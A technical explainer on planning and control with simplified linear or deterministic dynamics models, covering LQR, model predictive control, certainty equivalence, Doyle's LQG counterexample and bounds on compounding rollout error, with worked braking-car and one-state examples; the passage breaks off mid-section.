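# Planning with linear or deterministic models that do not match the real system

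## How planners use simple models, and how the models can be wrong

Many autonomous machines, such as self-driving cars, drones and chemical plant controllers, choose their actions by predicting what those actions will do. The predictions come from a dynamics model, a mathematical rule that predicts the next state of a system from its present state and the action taken. The state is the list of numbers that determines what can happen next. For a car, these might be its position and speed. A program called the planner tries candidate actions on the model and compares the predicted results before the machine acts. The resulting policy gives an action for each state the machine may reach.

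Every dynamics model simplifies the system it describes. Many planners simplify further by using a model that is linear or allows only one outcome per action, because such models are quick to solve. Even if the resulting plan is the best possible one for the model, its results on the real system can range from almost perfect performance to a collision.

A planner works in a loop. It starts from the latest measurement of the system's state and uses the model to predict, one step at a time, the effect of a candidate sequence of actions. The model's output at each step becomes its input at the next. This kind of prediction is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is the horizon. The planner adds up penalties over the rollout for time, energy and distance from the target, with a heavy penalty for hitting something. It does the same for other sequences and picks the one with the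 lowest total, and the machine acts. Sensors then measure the new state, and the loop starts again. The difference between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured is the residual.

### Linear and deterministic models

A linear model has the form x' = Ax + Bu, where x is the present state, u the action, x' the next state, and A and B are tables of fixed numbers (matrices). Take a car approaching an obstacle. Its state consists of the remaining distance d and the speed v, and its action is a brake pedal u between 0 (released) and 1 (fully down). Over a time step of a tenth of a second, and ignoring the small change of speed within the step,

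d' = d − 0.1v

v' = v − 0.1bu

where b is the deceleration at full braking. The numbers in front of d and v make up A, and b sits in B. Linearity means that effects scale and add: half the pedal gives half the slowing, at any speed.

A deterministic model gives exactly one next state for each state and action. The car model is both deterministic and linear, but a model can have either property without the other. Adding a random term to the car model's linear equation would make it stochastic while keeping it linear, and a deterministic model can be nonlinear.

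Planners usually use simple models like these to save time. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second, which leaves a tenth of a second for each plan. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write that a robot can almost never reason with a high-fidelity model in that time. Their own quadcopter's planner tracked only its position in three dimensions and assumed it could change velocity instantly. In their fuller flight model, which has six state variables, the aircraft has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so the planner can produce a path that the aircraft cannot fly. A deterministic model also saves time because each sequence of actions has only one possible future. If each action had two possible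 outcomes, a sequence of 20 actions would have about a million.

Linear models also have exact solutions. Recht (2018) points out in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that linear dynamics are the only class that guarantees a convex set of constraints. If the objective is also convex, any plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Linear models also need little data. In one of Recht's simulations, of a mass pushed along a line, ten samples were enough to estimate the model to three digits and produce a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient, a method that learns by trial and error without a model, needed thousands of times as many samples. The simulated mass really was linear, however, which favoured the linear model. Linear models also make it possible to prove properties of the controller, most importantly that it will bring the system to rest at its target.

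Recht defends linear models on the grounds that many real systems are close to linear over the range in which people operate them, and that engineers work hard to keep them so. Where a system is clearly nonlinear, engineers replace its curve with the tangent at an operating point, a step called linearization. For a pendulum balanced upright, the turning effect of gravity is proportional to the sine of the tilt, but the linear model uses the tilt itself. The linear figure is too high by half a percent at 10 degrees and by 57 percent at 90 degrees. Gammelli and colleagues warn that a controller built on the tangent may even destabilize the system far from the operating point.

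### Three ways of planning with them

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal controller for a linear system whose cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state x and action u, xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. The optimal policy is a single matrix multiplication, u = −Kx. The Riccati equation gives K from Q, R and the system matrices A and B. For a long horizon K is constant, so the controller can compute it once and reuse it.

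LQR also makes deterministic planning look safer than it is. Suppose random noise e, with mean zero, adds to the predicted state x. The expected value of (x + e)² is x² plus the variance of e, and no action changes that variance. The noise therefore raises the expected cost without changing the best action, as Recht notes, so a planner can safely ignore it. This argument requires a quadratic cost and noise that simply adds to the state, and many problems have neither.

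Plain LQR also ignores limits, such as how far a pedal can be pressed. Receding-horizon control, better known as model predictive control (MPC), takes them into account. The planner optimizes a sequence of actions over the whole horizon, subject to the limits, but the machine carries out only the first action. It then measures the state again, and the planner discards the rest of the sequence and makes a new plan. Gammelli and colleagues trace the method to chemical plants of the 1970s, which changed slowly enough for the computers of the time to keep up. Robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second. Replanning compensates for much of the model error, because each new plan starts from the system's actual state. In Recht's example, MPC kept a simulated humanoid robot upright even with a poorly specified model.

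Either method can be used with certainty equivalence, which means planning as if the estimated model were exactly true. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) defines it for LQR as solving the problem with the estimates of A and B, disregarding their error, and using the resulting controller on the true system. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it as setting each uncertain parameter to its mean and predicting forward without noise. Recht says that a planner of this kind is solving the wrong problem, but that it may work well in practice if the model and system are close. The suboptimality gap measures how well it works, as the extra cost of its policy compared with the best policy for the real system. In LQR, that gap shrinks with the square of the model error once the error is small enough.

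### Four faults

A model with parameter error has the right form but the wrong numbers. Mass, friction and inertia are hard to measure, and a small error in some parameters can matter a great deal. Recht describes a data centre with three heat sources, each of which grows about 1 percent hotter per step if left alone, so the relevant entry of the matrix A is 1.01. An estimate of 0.99 is off by only 2 percent, but in the model that source cools by itself, so the planner applies less cooling to it.

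A model is misspecified when its form is wrong, so no choice of parameter values makes it match the real system. For example, a linear model predicts that doubling the command to a motor always doubles the force, but a real motor produces no more force once it reaches its limit, which engineers call saturation. Contact causes a worse mismatch, because a walking robot obeys one set of equations with its foot in the air and another with its foot on the ground, and surfaces in contact can stick, slip or separate. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms, lists motor delay, bending parts and backlash (play between gear teeth) among the effects that current simulators capture only in part. More data of the same sort will not correct a misspecified model, because it only helps determine which model of the wrong form fits best.

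Models can also omit randomness. The same action in the same measured state can lead to different results, but the model includes only one of them. For example, wheels and feet meet loose gravel, debris and patches of uneven friction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulators typically either ignore such effects or reduce them to simple bell-curve noise, which misses how disturbances cluster in space and time.

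A model can also start out accurate and become wrong when the system changes, slowly or suddenly, during operation. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) considers industrial processes whose physical parameters drift until a model predictive controller with a fixed model no longer controls them acceptably. *Contingency Detection Integrated Model Predictive Control for Resilient Load Frequency Control* (2026) deals with keeping a power grid's frequency steady. When a fault suddenly switches the grid into a different operating mode, the old model mispredicts even if electricity demand stays the same.

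*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), on heavy machinery, divides the faults differently, into parametric uncertainty, unmodelled dynamics and disturbances, and counts changing parameters under the first. Change deserves its own category because testing before deployment cannot find it. In practice, the faults also occur together. For example, a robot's battery, which simulators rarely include, loses voltage under load and with age, which lowers the motors' maximum torque. A model without the battery therefore omits a torque limit that changes during use.

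### A car that brakes too late

Suppose the car from the linear model is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer round it. Braking at a constant rate b from speed v, it stops in v²/(2b) metres. The planner's model has b = 8 m/s², so it predicts a stopping distance of 400/16 = 25 m. Braking earlier would make the trip longer, so the fastest plan is to hold full speed until 25 m before the obstacle and then brake as hard as possible. But the tyres are wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², so it needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. After 25 m of braking, the square of its speed is still 400 − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

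Replanning ten times a second does not save the car. The residual first appears when the car starts braking. The model predicts that the car will lose 0.8 m/s in the first step, but it loses only 0.5 m/s. With a corrected model, the planner chooses full braking, which the car is already doing. The correct number could have saved the car 15 m and three quarters of a second earlier, but the car had not braked yet, so there was no residual to learn from. By the time the residual appears, the car is in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach safety.

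A light touch of the brakes at 60 m would have given little or no warning, because a real tyre transmits gentle braking about as well wet as dry. Water lowers the maximum braking force. In the linear model, slowing is proportional to pedal input, so any touch would reveal b. The model therefore has the wrong form as well as the wrong value of b, and because the form is wrong, the error in b goes unnoticed until the car brakes hard.

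The same error of 3 m/s² would have been harmless if the plan had begun braking at 60 m. It was dangerous because the plan was at the limit of what the model allowed, and optimization pushes plans towards that limit because leaving a margin takes more time. A planner with a correct model can still fail if its horizon is too short. Gammelli and colleagues describe an MPC car that brakes too late for this reason. If the car really can brake at 8 m/s² and the horizon is one second, its rollouts at full speed do not reach the obstacle until the car is 20 m away, and even full braking from there ends in an impact at about 9 m/s.

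Now suppose the grip is 8 m/s² on nine trips in ten and 5 m/s² on the tenth, and the planner cannot tell beforehand which it will be. A certainty-equivalent planner uses the mean, 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7, and brakes at 400/15.4, or about 26 m. On nine trips the car stops with a metre to spare, and on the tenth it crashes at just under 12 m/s. This happens even though the estimate of the mean is right, because no road in the example has a grip of 7.7. Using the mean moves the braking point back by only one metre, but on the low-grip road the car has to brake fifteen metres earlier than it would with a grip of 8. The result about noise in LQR does not apply here, because the randomness multiplies the action instead of adding to the state and the penalty for a crash is not quadratic. A planner that kept both values in its model and penalized crashing heavily enough would start to brake at 40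 m every time. If it braked at 5 m/s² on dry days too, it would lose three quarters of a second per stop.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a policy does in the two. A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap, as it does for a car that brakes at 60 m. Showing that a model is wrong therefore doesn't show that its plans fail.

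Theorems give the firmest but narrowest conclusions, because they hold for every case that meets their assumptions but don't establish whether a given machine meets them. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) first proves stability for a system without noise, disturbances or parameter error, then proves a second theorem that allows all three. The second theorem relies on constants that the paper shows to exist, but an engineer would still have to find out how large they are. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) makes assumptions about the mismatch itself. It requires the model to be exact at the target state and its error to grow no faster than in proportion to the size of the state and action. A steady crosswind missing from the model breaks that condition, since the real aircraft drifts where the model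 predicts it will stay at rest.

Simulation is the best tool for finding out which fault causes which failure, because the experimenter sets the error and knows the truth. A simulation can also repeat a run exactly, but its "real system" is another model. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies, and Recht suspects that this happens in a popular set of simulated walking tasks. Hardware tests include effects that nobody thought to model, but they usually consist of few runs in conditions that the testers chose.

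Clinical trials and operational records can measure how often things go wrong for real patients, drivers or pilots. But they usually cover a whole product, including its sensors, alarms and human users, and seldom isolate the effect of the dynamics model. Accident and recall reports can show that a particular failure happened outside the laboratory, and sometimes trace it to a particular wrong prediction, but they can't give a failure rate because they leave out the times when nothing went wrong.

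## Theorems on linear planners with a wrong linear model

Theorems about planning with a wrong model are most complete for the case that suits a linear planner best, where the real system is also linear, the cost is quadratic, and only the numbers in the model's matrices are wrong. LQR then has one exact solution for the model and another for the real system, so one can calculate the suboptimality gap.

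The real system moves by x' = Ax + Bu + w, where w is random noise with mean zero, and the planner tries to minimize the long-run average cost per step. The solution of the Riccati equation, a matrix P, determines both the gain K and the lowest achievable cost. A certainty-equivalent planner uses estimates in place of the true A and B, so it gets a somewhat different gain. Replanning does not correct this error, because the same model gives the same gain at every step if the actions have no limits.

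### One wrong number

A simple example is the single-state system x' = ax + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step. The true a is 1.2, so the state grows by 20 percent per step without control. The Riccati equation reduces to p² − a²p − 1 = 0, whose positive root is p = 1.95. This is both the lowest total cost from x = 1 without noise and the lowest average cost per step when noise of variance 1 is added at each step. The best gain is k = ap/(1 + p) = 0.79, which multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41 at each step.

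If a planner's estimate of a is wrong, the same formulas give it a wrong gain k. The real state is then multiplied by c = 1.2 − k at each step, and the total cost is (1 + k²)/(1 − c²) if c lies between −1 and 1.

| Estimate of a | Error | Factor c per step | Total cost | Extra cost | Extra cost if it grew as the square of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
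| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 2.09 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 2.66 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 4.66 | 139% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 65.6 | 3,260% | 104% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.05 | infinite | – | 132% |

The extra cost is nearly proportional to the square of the error for errors up to about 0.2. At an error of 0.6, it is more than twice what this square law gives. The state diverges once the estimate falls below about 0.386.

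Overestimating does less harm. An estimate of 1.8 is also off by 0.6, but it adds only 58 percent to the cost, and the state does not diverge until the estimate passes about 2.53. Too much control wastes effort and eventually overshoots, but too little lets the state of an unstable system grow. An estimate below 1 can lead to too little control because the state in the model decays without any.

### Why the gap grows with the square of the error

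Mania, Tu and Recht, in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the same pattern holds for linear systems of any size. If the estimates of A and B are each within ε of their true values, and ε is small enough, the suboptimality gap is at most Cε², where the constant C depends on the system. Their proof traces how the model error affects the Riccati solution, then the gain, and then the cost.

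The hard part is the Riccati step, which has to show that an error of ε in the model changes P by at most a constant times ε. One of the paper's two proofs starts with the sequence of states that the real system passes through under the best policy. If the system is controllable, meaning that some series of actions can take it from any state to any other, then slightly different actions can make the estimated system pass through the same states every few steps. These actions increase the cost by an amount proportional to ε, and the best plan for the estimated system cannot cost more than they do. Swapping the two systems gives the bound in the other direction.

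The best action at each step is the lowest point of a bowl-shaped quadratic function whose coefficients come from A, B and P. A small change in the coefficients moves the lowest point by a proportional amount, so the error in the gain is also proportional to ε.

The square appears only in the cost. The best gain sits at the minimum of the real cost, where the slope is zero, so a small error in the gain has no first-order effect. For the one-state system the relation is exact:

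extra cost = (1 + p) × (error in k)² × (sum of the squared states)

This formula also explains why the square law breaks down. As the estimate falls from 1.1 to 0.4, the product of the first two factors rises from 0.024 to 1.01, a little slower than the square of the error. The cost rises so sharply because the system is approaching instability. At an estimate of 0.4, the controller shrinks the state by less than 1 percent a step, so the sum of the squared states rises from 1.3 to 63.

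Mania, Tu and Recht show that no single threshold for a "small enough" model error works for every system. In their example, the real system is x' = x + εu and the estimated model is x' = x. The action has no effect in the model, so the Riccati equation has no solution, however small ε is. For other systems, the threshold depends on the true A and B, which the planner does not know.

The proved threshold is also extremely conservative. For the one-state system, the general bound covers only errors below about 0.0005, although the real system tolerates an underestimate of 0.81. The paper says its formulas were chosen to be short rather than tight, so the small threshold is due more to the proof than to the system. The theorem is good evidence for the shape of the curve when the model error is small, but it is not much use for certifying a particular controller.

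### Planning for a range of models

A planner can account for every model consistent with the data instead of treating the estimate as exact. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) fit a model to experiments, bound its error, and then look for a controller that performs well even if the error is as large as the bound allows. They can estimate the bound by repeatedly generating artificial data from the fitted model, refitting the model to those data, and measuring how far each new estimate is from the original.

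The one-state system shows the benefit of designing for the worst case. Suppose the estimate and the error bound are both 0.6, so a could be anything from 0 to 1.2. The fixed gain with the lowest worst-case cost is 0.6. On the real system, this cautious gain costs 2.13, which is 9 percent above the optimum, while the certainty-equivalent gain costs 4.66. If the estimate had been right, the cautious gain would have cost 14 percent more than the certainty-equivalent one. With an estimate of 0.3 and a bound of 0.9, the certainty-equivalent controller fails to stabilize the system, while the cautious one keeps it stable at a cost of 5.7.

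Finding the worst case exactly is intractable for larger systems, so Dean and colleagues minimize an upper bound instead. The bound depends on a number h, which is roughly the size of the possible model error times the most that the modelled control loop can amplify a disturbance. If h is below 1, the controller stabilizes every system in the range. Checking this requires only the model and the error bound, and the check works for certainty-equivalent controllers too. In the one-state case, h is 0.99 for the estimate of 0.4 (error bound 0.8) and 1.05 for the estimate of 0.3 (error bound 0.9), which agrees with the table.

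Their guarantee is linear in the error, so halving the error halves the extra cost it allows, whereas the quadratic theorem would quarter it. However, the linear guarantee applies to much larger errors. For the one-state system, with the effect of the action known exactly, it covers errors up to about 0.12, more than two hundred times the range of the quadratic theorem. The bound is loose. At an error of 0.1 it allows a cost 3.4 times the optimum, while the actual cost of certainty equivalence is 1.6 percent above the optimum. In a simulation by Dean and colleagues, planning as if the estimated model were exact often produced an unstable system even with abundant data, while the robust design found a stabilizing controller from few observations.

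The difference matters most when deciding how much data to collect. Estimation error is usually proportional to one over the square root of the number of experiments, so running 100 times as many experiments cuts the bound on the gap by a factor of 100 under the quadratic theorem and 10 under the linear one.

Not every robust controller has this drawback. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed a robust controller that minimizes the worst-case suboptimality gap rather than the usual worst-case cost. Its gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of experiments, the same rate as for certainty equivalence, but with a constant that is at least as large. They conjecture that the larger constant is unavoidable. Their experiments support this, but they have no proof.

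The robust controller still has the advantage when data are scarce. The certainty-equivalence bound applies only above an amount of data that grows with the tenth power of the size of P, which is large for systems with a high control cost. The robust controller's bound often requires much less data, but the controller is difficult to compute even for linear systems. Fujinami and colleagues also studied domain randomization, which minimizes the average cost over many sampled models. This is easier to compute than the robust controller and matches certainty equivalence once data are plentiful. These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a method may do better than its bound.

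### When the planner must also estimate the state

LQR needs a measurement of the whole state, but sensors often measure only part of it, such as position but not speed. The standard remedy is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which applies the LQR gain to an estimate of the state from a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the state with the model, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the residual. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

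In continuous time, LQR by itself keeps the system stable even if the actuator multiplies every command by an unmodelled factor, as long as the factor is above one half. Controllers that act in discrete steps tolerate a narrower range of factors, which for the one-state system is 0.25 to 2.77. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

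One counterexample was enough to prove it. Doyle's system has two states, and its sensor measures one of them. The designer chooses a weight q, which penalizes deviations of the state, and a figure σ for the strength of the noise that disturbs the system. The optimal control gain is then proportional to f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's correction is proportional to d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now let the real actuator multiply each command by m, while the filter's model still has m = 1. Stability requires

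1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q and σ both 1, df is about 18, so an actuator 6 percent stronger than the model is enough to destabilize the system. A set of informal notes, *doyle counterexample*, gives the full tolerated range of actual to modeled actuator strength as 0.92 to 1.06. If the sensors measured both states, the LQR gain would tolerate any ratio above 0.47. Increasing q or σ can make df arbitrarily large and the margin arbitrarily small. Raising σ alone to a trillion lowers the upper limit to about 1.0000002.

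Errors build up in the loop between the filter and the controller. The filter uses the model to predict how each action changes the unmeasured state. If the actuator is stronger than in the model, the filter estimates that state wrongly, the controller acts on the wrong estimate, and the next prediction is wrong again. High gains in the filter and controller amplify the error on each pass. Some engineers had informally increased q or σ to make a controller less sensitive, but in Doyle's example increasing either makes it more sensitive.

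The system is not especially hard to control. According to *doyle counterexample*, a conventional PID controller, which responds to the measured error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, tolerates any factor above 0.33. The fragility comes from optimizing the whole controller for a model treated as exact. Doyle noted that counterexamples with stable systems are also easy to construct.

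Mania, Tu and Recht's extension of their quadratic theorem to LQG is consistent with Doyle's example. Each LQG problem that meets the theorem's conditions has some threshold of model error below which the square law holds, and Doyle's example shows that this threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) relate this to the amount of data needed. They prove a lower bound on the extra cost for any algorithm that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a stabilizing linear controller. The bound is large when the cost is sensitive to a parameter that is poorly determined by the data, as in some variants of Doyle's example. Neither a cleverer algorithm nor a longer history of observations as its input can avoid this bound. Experiments that target the sensitive parameters can help, as can changing the system's design.

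### When no choice of numbers is right

So far the model has had the right form, so more data would eventually correct it. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies a planner that builds its model as a weighted sum of a few fixed matrices and learns only the weights. The real system is linear, but no choice of weights matches it, so more data cannot fully correct the model. A number d, between 0 and 1, measures how far the available matrices are from the right ones.

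Suppose the model of the one-state system has the form x' = θ(x + u), with one adjustable number θ. No value of θ makes it match the real system, x' = 1.2x + u. If engineers fit θ to test data in which x and u vary independently and by equal amounts, it settles at 1.1 however much data they collect. The average cost under the resulting gain is 3.3 percent higher than under the best gain. When the noise has variance 1, the excess is 0.064 per step, which adds up to 64 after a thousand steps and 64,000 after a million.

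Collecting the data in a different way gives a different model. If a controller with u = −0.5x is running during the tests, the best fit is θ = 1.4. The model then predicts x' = 0.7x, which is exactly right apart from the noise. The residuals therefore don't reveal that the model overstates the effect of the action by 40 percent. This error would show only if the controller did something else.

Lee and colleagues measure the accumulated loss as regret, the total cost over T steps minus T times the lowest average cost. Their planner refits its weights at intervals, uses the certainty-equivalent gain in between, and falls back on a safe initial controller if the state or the gain grows too large. When ordinary operation reveals the weights, the expected regret is at most

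c₁ log²T + c₂d²T.

The first term comes from learning the weights and soon flattens out. The second grows in proportion to time whenever d is above zero, as the quadratic theorem would suggest, because a model error proportional to d adds a loss proportional to d² at every step. The bound is weaker if the planner has to add random actions to learn the weights. The coefficient of its linear term is then proportional to √d, partly because the algorithm never reduces the random actions below a level set by √d. Halving d therefore reduces the coefficient by only 29 percent, compared with 75 percent when no random actions are needed.

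These are upper bounds, but the paper argues that some linear growth is unavoidable unless the planner also corrects the matrices. In one simulation, of a linearized cart balancing a pole, the planner took its matrices from data on five similar carts and had five weights to learn, while a planner starting from nothing had 20 numbers to learn. With d at about 0.2, the planner using the other carts' data did much better at first but worse in the long run. The simulations did not meet the theorems' strict conditions on the size of d and the length of the first learning period, but the predicted trends still appeared.

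### Where real systems break the assumptions

Every system in these theorems, including the misspecified one of Lee, Rantzer and Matni, obeys a linear equation with fixed coefficients. The percentages in the table are therefore the same whether the state starts at 1 or at 1,000, because a state a thousand times larger calls for an action a thousand times larger. But brakes and motors have limits. If the action in the one-state system has to stay between −1 and 1, any state above 5 keeps growing whatever the controller does. The theorems do not cover systems with states that no action can bring back under control, or systems with contact like that between a walking robot and the ground.

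The coefficients also have to stay constant, so a theorem that holds for a robot with a fresh battery may not hold an hour later. The cost has to be quadratic, which rules out a fixed heavy penalty for a collision. The noise has to average zero, which rules out a steady crosswind. A poor gain magnifies the effect of such a wind. A constant push of 0.5 holds the one-state system at 0.84 under the best gain, and at about 63 under the gain planned with an estimate of 0.4.

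A plant that operators keep close to one temperature and pressure may meet these conditions closely enough for the theorems to be a fair guide. But a wrong model can push the system out of the range where a linear description holds. With noise of variance 1, the state of the one-state system typically strays about 1.1 from its target under the best gain, and about 7.9 under the gain planned with an estimate of 0.4. In the linear theory, the second case is still a stable system, but with a high cost. If the real system is linear only up to 5 from the target, it spends about half its time under that gain outside the range where the theorem applies.

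## Theorems on how prediction error grows with the horizon

LQR gives a formula for the controller, so the theorems for linear systems can compare finished controllers. A planner for a nonlinear system usually has no such formula, so it relies on rollouts. After one wrong prediction in a rollout, the next starts from the wrong state and adds its own error. Two numbers are enough to bound how fast the total error grows, whether or not the system is linear.

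### The rollout bound

The first number, e, is the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct starting state. The second, L, is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. With L = 1.1, two drones 1 m apart that receive the same command are at most 1.1 m apart one step later.

Let d(k) be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps of a fixed sequence of actions. To bound it, take a third state, which is the model's one-step prediction from the real state at step k − 1. This third state lies within e of the real state at step k, because the model started from the correct place. It lies within L·d(k − 1) of the rollout's state at step k, because the model applied the same action to two states d(k − 1) apart. Adding the two distances gives

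d(k) ≤ L·d(k − 1) + e.

The rollout starts from the measured state, so d(0) = 0 if the measurement is exact. Then d(1) is at most e, d(2) at most e(1 + L), and after k steps

d(k) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for random systems as well. There they measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. They also show that L can be the stretch of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller. For e = 0.01 the bound gives:

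| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

The columns differ because every step multiplies the errors already present by L. At L = 0.9, an error from the first step shrinks to 14 percent of its original size by step 20, and the total error is at most e/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the rollout. A cooling cup of coffee behaves like this. It ends up at room temperature whatever temperature it starts at, so a mistake about the first minute hardly affects a forecast for the next hour.

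At L = 1.1, the error from the first step has grown sixfold by step 20. Similarly, a small difference in the tilt of a pencil balanced on its point soon becomes a large one. A better model helps less in such a system. Halving e at L = 1 doubles the number of steps before the error reaches a given size, but at L = 1.1 it only increases that number from 20 to about 26.

The braking car from the first example lies on the border between the two. Its model overstates the braking by 3 m/s², so each tenth of a second adds 0.3 m/s to the error in speed, and nothing shrinks or amplifies the error already there. After 2.5 seconds the model predicts that the car has stopped, but the real car is still moving at 7.5 m/s and is about 9 m past the predicted position.

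Feedback can change L. Suppose the model of the one-state system x' = 1.2x + u again omits a constant push of 0.01. For a fixed sequence of actions, L is 1.2 and the rollout error reaches 1.9 after 20 steps. If the rollout instead applies the LQR gain at every step, as the real controller does, L falls to 0.41 and the error levels off at 0.017. Many MPC planners compare fixed sequences, so their predictions for distant steps can be far off even when the machine performs well because it replans.

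### Why the bound can be loose

In the constant-push example, the rollout error equals the bound, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models. Most rollouts have an error smaller than the bound, partly because the bound assumes that all the errors point in the same direction. If L = 1 and each step adds an error of 0.01 with a random sign, the typical error after 20 steps is 0.045, while the bound is 0.20.

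L is also a worst case over all states, so one unusual place can determine it. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, two robots stand side by side on a grid and both try to move up. If a wall blocks one of them, the distance between them along the grid lines grows from one square to two, so L = 2. With e = 0.01, the bound after 20 steps is more than 10,000 squares, even though most moves on the grid don't increase distances.

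The number e has the same drawback. A linear model of a pendulum may be almost exact near its operating point and useless far from it, but the single value e has to cover both regions. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore proposes to learn how much error accumulates around each state, and to plan further ahead where the model is accurate.

Since the bound depends on the smaller L, an engineer could try to improve it by forcing the model to have a small L, but this can increase e. If the real system is x' = 1.2x and the model is not allowed to stretch distances, the model x' = x is wrong by up to 0.2 per step for states between −1 and 1. Another approach is to avoid feeding predictions back into the model, so that errors no longer pass from one prediction to the next. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*,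 train a model that predicts a whole block of future states at once from the present state and a block of actions. The direct prediction still has some error, and in an unstable system a small mistake in the measured starting state still grows.

### From prediction error to lost performance

A wrong prediction does harm only if it leads to a worse action. Theorems about lost performance usually sum costs over an infinite horizon and multiply a cost k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The planner then looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

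Suppose that an error of one unit in the state changes the cost of a step by at most one unit. Asadi and colleagues discount the rollout bound and add it up over all steps. For a fixed way of acting, the model's estimate of the total cost is then wrong by at most

eγ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)),

provided that γL is below 1. With γ = 0.99, this is 908 times e for L = 0.9 and 9,900 times e for L = 1. For L = 1.1 there is no finite bound. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound with the same denominator for policies under which the model shrinks distances, so the theory promises much smaller losses for stable systems.

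Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from planning itself. Their planner fits a model to recorded data and computes the best policy for that model. If it solves the model exactly, its policy costs more than any other policy by at most

M × H × ε, with H = γR/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the model's average one-step error on the data, M is a mismatch factor between the data and the policies, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of a step. With R = 1, H is 380 for γ = 0.95 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so making the horizon five times as long makes the bound 26 times as large. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because the model can err at any of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each error can affect the cost of about as many later steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022)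 calls this growth a major issue of model learning.

The theorem is useful only when the model is very accurate. Ross and Bagnell measure ε by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and real probabilities of each next state, so it lies between 0 and 2. A deterministic model that predicts the wrong next state once in a hundred steps has an ε of 0.02. With M = 1, the bound then allows an extra cost of 7.6 for γ = 0.95, where the costs of any two policies differ by at most 20. For γ = 0.99 it allows 198, which is useless because the costs of any two policies differ by at most 100. Ross and Bagnell construct examples that reach their bound exactly, so tightening it requires further assumptions about the problem.

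This measure of error suits discrete states, such as squares on a grid, better than continuous ones, such as a car's speed. If a deterministic model predicts 20.00 m/s and the actual speed is 20.01 m/s, ε is at its maximum of 2, just as it would be for a prediction of 5 m/s. The Wasserstein distance avoids this because it depends on how far apart the two speeds are.

The theorem is useful because it doesn't assume that the model has the right form. Ross and Bagnell split ε into a part due to limited data, which shrinks as data accumulate, and the error of the best available model, which remains. If the model is misspecified, this remaining error limits how far more data can lower the guaranteed bound on the loss.

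These bounds guarantee a small loss when the error is small, but a large error need not cause a large loss. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained models on a simulated task called TwoRoom, and the model with the worst one-step accuracy was by far the best for long-horizon planning. The more accurate models may have done worse because they led the planner to choose more extreme actions. With only three models, which also differed in how much history they used, the comparison cannot establish the cause.

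### Planning towards the model's mistakes

The mismatch factor M measures how well the data cover the states and actions that policies visit. For each state-action pair, a ratio compares the share of time a policy spends there with the share of the data collected there. The policy's mismatch is the largest of these ratios, and M is the average of the mismatches of the computed policy and the policy it is compared with.

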